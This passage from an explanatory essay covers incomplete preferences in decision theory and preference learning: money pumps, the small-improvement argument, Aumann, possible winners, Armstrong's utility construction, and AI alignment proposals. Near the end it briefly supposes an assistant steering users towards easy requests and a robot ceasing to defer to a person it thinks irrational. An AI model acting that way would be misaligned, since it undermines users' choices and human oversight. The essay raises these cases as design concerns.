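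Participants should be able to call two menus equally good or incomparable, and the researchers should keep both kinds of answer. If the program ties two menus, it succeeds only if the participant called them equally good, not if the participant called them incomparable, even though neither answer picks a winner. The researchers should also compare the program's score with that of a baseline ordering that has the same number of ties, such as the program's own ordering with the menu names shuffled.

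Researchers should repeat some questions a few days later, because people's inconsistency limits how well any program can match their answers. If people give the same answer 80% of the time, a program that matches 75% of their answers could be close to that limit. If they almost never changed their answers, the same score would leave much more room for improvement.

Researchers could also show people the completed ordering, or the reasons behind it, and ask for corrections. *Human-In-The-Loop Learning of Qualitative Preference Models* (2019) describes a program that explains the model it has learned from someone's choices, collects feedback and revises the model until the person stops. Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026), in *From Weights to Words*, put the inferences of preference models into ordinary language that people can edit. But people may accept a plausible explanation because a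 program offers it. A correction is more convincing if it improves predictions of choices the person later makes without seeing the explanation.

Finally, participants' choices should affect what they eat. The students in Toulouse ranked imaginary meals, so they lost nothing by answering carelessly. In a restaurant, researchers could draw one of the pairs at random and serve the menu the participant had chosen from it. They could also measure what Viappiani, Faltings and Pu (2006) call decision accuracy, which is how often people using a program find the option they like best. Testing a completion principle this way would require making each diner's favourite menu unavailable, because the statements alone are often enough to identify it. The program would choose a replacement, which the diner could swap for another menu after seeing the full list.

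## Whether the gaps should be filled

If a diner says two menus are incomparable, a program that ranks them is wrong about that pair, but there may be practical reasons to rank them anyway. People who favour completion usually argue that a program has to act, that it needs a second choice when her favourite is unavailable, and that an agent with gaps in its preferences can accept a series of trades that leaves it worse off.

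### Acting without a ranking

A waiter has to bring something, even if the diner can't compare the menus the kitchen still has. Elliott Thornley, a philosopher who works on AI safety, argues in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023) that choosing one option doesn't amount to ranking it at least as high as the others. People can pick arbitrarily between two options without finding them equally good. To act, a program only needs an undominated menu, meaning one that no available menu beats, and every partial ordering of a finite list has at least one.

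The program does need a rule for picking, such as tossing a coin, and it has to keep its picks separate from her preferences. If it brings fish with red wine and cake instead of meat with white wine and cake, and records the choice as hers, a coin toss will influence every later recommendation.

A program can safely treat gaps as ties if no three options form the pattern identified in *Why Not Subagents?*, where one option ranks above another and a third is not ranked against either. The diner's full set of eight menus contained this pattern, which is why ties failed there.

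When the diner's favourite menu runs out, the program can look for undominated menus among the rest. There are three if she prefers fish, white wine and cake, other things being equal. The argument from the next best is therefore strongest when nobody can ask her which of the three she wants, for instance because she ordered a week of meals in advance and went on holiday. Even then, the program can follow one of the 48 rankings that fit her statements without claiming that the ranking is hers.

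### A series of bad trades

Suppose the diner has a voucher for fish with red wine and cake. A trader offers to exchange it for meat with white wine and cake. She can't compare the two, so she may accept. The trader then offers fish with red wine and ice cream in exchange for the meat menu. She can't compare those either, so she may accept again. She now has her original menu, but with ice cream instead of the cake she prefers.

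Philosophers call such a series of trades a money pump. Ruth Chang suggested one of this form in 1997, and Gustafsson analyses it in detail in *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022). A complete ordering would protect the person trading. If she ranked the first two menus equally, she would have to rank the meat menu above fish with red wine and ice cream, so she would refuse the second trade.

Thornley proposes a policy that protects her without completing her preferences. Under this policy, she never chooses an option that is worse than one she has already turned down. Once she has given up fish with red wine and cake, she refuses the same meal with ice cream. This doesn't go against her preferences, because she doesn't prefer the ice cream menu to the meat menu she is holding. More generally, the policy never requires an agent to act against its preferences if its strict preferences are transitive,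 it knows which trades are coming, and it can predict its own later choices.

Gustafsson objects that the original menu is no longer available when the trader considers the second trade, so it shouldn't affect her choice. His objection relies on Decision-Tree Separability, the principle that a choice should depend only on the options that are still open. If the principle holds, her mistake must have been the first trade, which could leave her with something worse than she had and couldn't lead to anything better. She should therefore avoid such risks.

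But this caution makes her vulnerable to a different series of offers. She again starts with fish, red wine and cake, and a fee of £1 or £2 is too small to give her a preference between that menu and the meat one. She knows all four offers in advance, and accepting any of them ends the series.

| Offer | Menu | Fee |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Fish, red wine, cake | £1 |
| 2 | Fish, red wine, cake | £2 |
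| 3 | Meat, white wine, cake | None |
| 4 | Meat, white wine, cake | £1 |

If she refuses all four, she keeps her fish menu and pays nothing. To decide, she reasons backwards:

- At the fourth offer, she could go either way.
- At the third, refusing might lead her to pay £1 for a meat menu she could have had free, and can't lead to anything she prefers to the free one. She would accept.
- At the second, she therefore expects a refusal to get her the free meat menu. She can't compare that with fish for £2, so she could go either way.
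- At the first, refusing might lead her to pay £2 for fish, and can't lead to anything she prefers to fish for £1. She accepts, and pays £1 for a menu she already had.

Thornley's policy also blocks this series. After refusing fish at £1, she won't pay £2 for it, and after refusing the free meat menu, she won't pay £1 for it. She ends up with one of the two menus and pays no fee.

The disagreement is therefore about whether options she has turned down may affect a later choice. Gustafsson asks what rationality requires of a person, but a shopping program only has to avoid the loss, and it can easily keep a list of refused offers. The abstract of *On Money Pumps* reports the more general result that behaviour can violate all the standard consistency assumptions and still be invulnerable to money pumps.

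Another reply is that such policies complete the preferences after all. *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* proposes a rule, Dynamic Strong Maximality, under which an agent chooses among whole plans instead of judging each step separately. A reader of the proposal objected that this just moves the completing to the first step. The objection has some merit, because once the diner has traded her fish menu away, she behaves as if she preferred the meat menu to the one with ice cream. But the commitment lasts only for that series of trades, and a program doesn't have to record it as her opinion of the two menus.

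### A small improvement that settles nothing

The main argument that some gaps are real, and not just ties, starts from what happens when one option gets slightly better. Joseph Raz and Chang are among the philosophers who have used it. Applied to the diner, it has three premises:

1. She prefers neither the fish menu nor the meat menu.
2. She prefers the fish menu with a free chocolate to the fish menu without one.
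3. She doesn't prefer the fish menu with the chocolate to the meat menu.

If the two original menus were equally good, anything better than the fish menu would also be better than the meat menu, including the fish menu with the chocolate added. But adding the chocolate doesn't make the fish menu better than the meat menu, so the original menus weren't equally good.

In Thornley's example, someone choosing between two pots of ten dollars is indifferent, and an extra dollar in either pot settles the choice. But adding a dollar to a Fabergé egg may leave someone just as undecided between the egg and a long-lost wedding album.

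One reply is that the diner doesn't know her own preferences well enough. Perhaps the meat menu would suit her slightly better, and her hesitation in the third premise is only uncertainty. Wang (2025), in *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, answers with Jean-Paul Sartre's example of a student who had to choose between joining the Free French forces and staying with his elderly mother. Even if he could predict exactly how much he would contribute to the war and how much his mother would suffer, the choice would still seem hard. Wang reports that most philosophers in the field agree, though some hold that all such choices are hard only because of ignorance. The argument is more convincing for the student than for the diner, who could learn a lot by tasting both meals.

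Another reply is that the comparison is vague. A person might have no sharp boundary between "better" and "not better", just as no exact number of hairs marks where someone stops being bald. *Money Pumps, Incompleteness, and Indeterminacy* discusses someone comparing a career in law with one as a clarinettist. The person may have incomplete preferences, or it may be indeterminate which career they prefer. Gustafsson argues that the difference between these two cases is crucial to whether money pumps can show that preferences must be transitive.

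One can also reject the assumption that whatever beats one of two equally good options must beat the other. People who ignore small differences can violate it. Chang instead holds that two options can be "on a par", a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal.

Whether a completion can be correct depends on why the diner's ranking has a gap. If she has a preference but doesn't know it, the completion can match it. If her preference is vague, several rankings are acceptable and none is the correct one. If she has no preference, the completion has nothing to match. Offering a free chocolate with one of two options can help a program rule out an exact tie, but it can't show whether her preference is unknown, vague or missing.

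### Aumann's argument

The economist Robert Aumann argued in *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom* (1962) that completeness is doubtful even as a standard of rational choice. He pointed out that some comparisons are too hypothetical or complex to answer honestly, and that others have no clear answer over some range of odds. For example, someone might prefer cocoa to a gamble with a 75% chance of coffee and a 25% chance of tea, and prefer the gamble if those chances are reversed, but be unwilling to name the exact odds that make the two equally good. Aumann saw no reason why rationality should require them to.

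He also showed how much of utility theory survives. With a finite set of basic outcomes and his other axioms, there is still a function u that respects every strict preference:

if x is strictly preferred to y, then u(x) > u(y)

A higher value of u does not always indicate a preference, because u also gives numbers to incomparable options. Usually many functions fit the same partial preferences. The option with the highest value under any of them is undominated, since anything better would have a higher value. A program can therefore use scores to choose a menu without treating every difference in score as a preference. This undercuts the argument that a program needs complete preferences to act, though someone still has to choose which function it uses.

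### Short lists and further questions

If the person is available, the program can show her the undominated options and let her choose. In *Database Querying under Changing Preferences*, Chomicki calls the operation that finds them "winnow". Suppose a buyer prefers newer cars within each make, and the database contains a 2002 Volkswagen, a 1997 Volkswagen and a 1997 Kia. Winnow removes the older Volkswagen and returns the other two.

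The buyer may be surprised to see the Kia, and realise that she prefers a Volkswagen to any other make of the same year. With that preference added, the 1997 Volkswagen beats the Kia. By transitivity, so does the 2002 Volkswagen, which is now the only result. The gap led her to state her preference about makes, so the program didn't have to guess it.

Sauro describes a similar use, in which a shopper named Alice is looking for a phone. She prefers the third-best brand with the best operating system to the second-best brand with the second-best system. But she also prefers the best brand with the second-best system to the second-best brand with the best system. Neither brand nor operating system always comes first for her, so giving the program a complete ordering would take about as much effort as comparing the phones herself. If the program returns a short list, she can also apply knowledge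 she didn't think to give it.

The list can be long. If a shopper has ten yes-or-no wishes and hasn't said which matter most, a shop could stock 252 products that each satisfy a different five of them, and none would beat another. The program then has to ask another question or use a completion to decide what to show first. If it uses a completion, it can still mark which comparisons hold in every completion, as robust ordinal regression does for additive scores.

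### Possible and necessary winners

Groups can also decide before everyone has ranked every option. Kathrin Konczak and Jérôme Lang's *Voting Procedures with Incomplete Preferences* (2005) defines a possible winner as a candidate that wins under at least one way of completing all the ballots, and a necessary winner as one that wins under every way.

Suppose three friends are choosing one dish to share. Each gives 2 points to their first choice, 1 to their second and none to their third, a method known as the Borda count. The first friend ranks the dishes fish, meat, vegetarian, and the second ranks them meat, fish, vegetarian. The third has said only that fish is better than vegetarian. Three full ballots fit that statement:

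| Third friend's full ballot | Fish | Meat | Vegetarian | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meat, fish, vegetarian | 4 | 5 | 0 | Meat |
| Fish, meat, vegetarian | 5 | 4 | 0 | Fish |
| Fish, vegetarian, meat | 5 | 3 | 1 | Fish |

Fish and meat are possible winners, the vegetarian dish isn't, and there is no necessary winner. Fish wins in two of the three completions, but that makes fish the more likely winner only if we assume something about how likely each ballot is.

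Asking the third friend whether they prefer fish to meat settles the vote. If they do, fish becomes a necessary winner, even though the ballot still doesn't compare meat with the vegetarian dish. Nobody needs to fill that gap, whether the friend has an unstated view about those two dishes or no view at all.

In *Preference Reasoning Under Partial Alternatives*, Huelsman (2024) applies the same distinction to cases where the buyer's preferences are complete but the options are only partly described, as with used cameras in an online auction. One camera necessarily beats another if it wins whatever the missing details are, and possibly beats it if some details would make it win. If the buyer compares cameras one attribute at a time, a program can check both quickly by filling the blanks with the best and worst values. If the preferences are written as a ranked list of logical formulas, checking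 whether one camera could beat another is NP-complete.

### Armstrong's utility function

In 2019, the AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong set out to build a complete utility function from a person's partial preferences, so that an AI could act on it. He chose a utility function because he expected it to stay more stable than other kinds of preference if an AI modified itself. He described the process as constructing the function rather than learning it because he didn't think people had consistent preferences for an AI to discover.

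Armstrong first defined a partial preference as a comparison between two values of some feature, with everything else the same, which is close to the ceteris paribus reading. His example in *Toy model piece #4* compares a chocolate ice cream with a kick in the groin. In *Partial preferences and models*, he wondered whether he was redoing existing work, and a reader of a later post pointed him to CP-nets.

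The earlier definition couldn't express "the more people smile, the better", because each partial preference could compare only two values. That statement requires a chain of comparisons, in which three people smiling is better than two, and two is better than one. In *Toy model piece #1*, Armstrong therefore redefined partial preferences as preorders, which can contain chains of any length.

A preorder still leaves gaps between chains, which Armstrong filled by giving every chain the same average score. A chain of n + 1 outcomes gets scores from −n to n in steps of two, and an outcome that the preference doesn't compare with anything gets 0. This puts such an outcome in the middle, whereas the two specificity principles place it at the top or the bottom. For preorders with a more complicated shape, an optimisation procedure keeps the average at zero and makes the differences in score between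 neighbouring outcomes as even as possible. Outcomes in a cycle get the same score.

Suppose the diner ranks four wines with fish and three with meat, but never compares a fish menu with a meat one. The fish menus score −3, −1, 1 and 3, and the meat menus −2, 0 and 2. Her favourite fish menu scores higher than her favourite meat menu only because the fish list is longer. If the restaurant adds two wines almost identical to her least favourite with meat, but slightly worse, the meat menus score from −4 to 4. Her favourite meat menu now scores higher than her favourite fish menu, although her opinion of the original seven hasn't changed.

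A reader raised this objection with a more abstract example. Armstrong answered that such trivial differences belong in a separate partial preference with a low weight. That would restore the original order, but it requires information about how strong each preference is, which a preorder doesn't contain.

Another reader imagined someone with one preference about worlds where everyone's needs are met and another about living in extreme poverty. Giving both groups of worlds the same average would make the good worlds and the bad ones equally good overall. Armstrong replied that the person would also have a third preference, that poverty is worse. That reply is reasonable if the program has collected the third preference, but the method gives no warning if it hasn't.

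About six weeks later, in *Toy model piece #4*, Armstrong gave up general preorders because they allowed too many kinds of structure. He instead matched each outcome with a single worse counterpart, such as the same world with one person fewer. Repeating this produces a chain, and the program scores outcomes only within their own chain. He no longer extended each partial preference to all outcomes at this stage, because doing so had failed when he combined several preferences.

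His *Full toy model for preference learning* shows what can go wrong when a program does fill the gaps. A robot sorts blue eggs and red cubes from a conveyor belt. It prefers objects not to move further along the belt, but has no preference between a blue egg on the belt and one elsewhere. The program therefore gives the two cases equal average scores, which leaves some places on the belt with a positive score when common sense suggests that none should have one. Armstrong calls these "very odd values". He removes them by giving the robot a preference that only its preferences involving the sorting bins should matter. This repair depended on him noticing the problem and choosing a suitable preference to fix it.

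### Should an AI system have complete preferences?

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues against treating a person's values as one complete ordering. Its example is a choice between staying in a democracy at serious risk of poverty and moving to a country with material security but no political freedom. A single score must place one option above the other or treat them as equal. An AI system using such a score might steer people towards particular careers or forms of society before they have decided which they prefer.

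They propose modelling decisions in three stages. A person first evaluates the options by separate standards, then weighs those standards against each other where possible, and finally decides using an ordering that may still have gaps. They suggest representing the gaps with CP-nets, scores with several components, or scores that are ranges. They concede that a bare list of comparisons would be too long and give little guidance in new situations, so any replacement for utility functions must also be compact.

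Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest giving general-purpose assistants preferences that are complete only within a context. An assistant asked for dinner could rank every menu, but it would have no preference between being asked for dinner and being asked for something else. If it scored both situations on one scale, it would have a reason to steer the user towards requests that are easier to satisfy. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues acknowledge that nobody yet knows how to build such preferences into AI systems at scale.

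*The Specification Trap* (2025) adds to the case against complete preferences. It starts from the philosopher Isaiah Berlin's view that values such as liberty and equality have no common measure. If Berlin is right, a utility function has to settle real conflicts with arbitrary weights, switch between orderings, or leave some values out.

*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* identifies a risk in forcing people to choose. In the game it studies, a robot learns a person's preferences from her choices and can act, do nothing or defer to her. If she has to choose between incomparable options, she may answer differently on different days, and the robot will mistake this for irrationality. In this game, a robot always defers to a fully rational person, but it may stop deferring to a less rational one unless it tracks its own uncertainty about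 what she wants. Letting her say "I can't compare these" would remove one source of apparent mistakes.

Wang agrees that AI systems should recognise incomparable options but doubts some of the proposed remedies. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want systems to follow standards suited to their social roles, such as those of a good assistant, but these standards can also conflict. A list of undominated options doesn't identify hard choices, because a person may clearly prefer one option on it to another. Wang also doubts that survey respondents could reliably tell "incomparable" from "equal" or "unsure".

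Wang's alternative is a group of scoring functions that each weigh the person's aims slightly differently. The program ranks one option above another only if every function scores it higher. Suppose one function gives fish 3 points and white wine 2, and another gives fish 2 and white wine 3. The first scores fish with red wine above meat with white, and the second does the reverse, so the program leaves the pair unranked. Adding a chocolate worth half a point to the fish menu doesn't change this, as the small-improvement argument requires. Adding something worth 2 points would make the fish menu score higher on both functions, so the program would rank it first.

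This approach resembles robust ordinal regression, except that the functions stand for reasonable ways of weighing values, not for guesses about one true set of scores. Wang hasn't tested the approach. The result would depend on which functions the designer includes, since a narrow range of weights would leave few choices open.

Wang also does not think that a system should always hand hard choices back to people. A self-driving car that did so would be dangerous. In such cases, someone has to settle the trade-offs in advance. Wang describes a study of liver transplants in the United States that simulated hundreds of policies for how far a donated organ should travel. Sharing organs more widely reduces differences between regions but increases transport time. The researchers ruled out any policy that was worse than another in some respect and better in none, and left the choice among the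 rest to policymakers. Once they choose a policy, the program can rank all patients as soon as an organ arrives.
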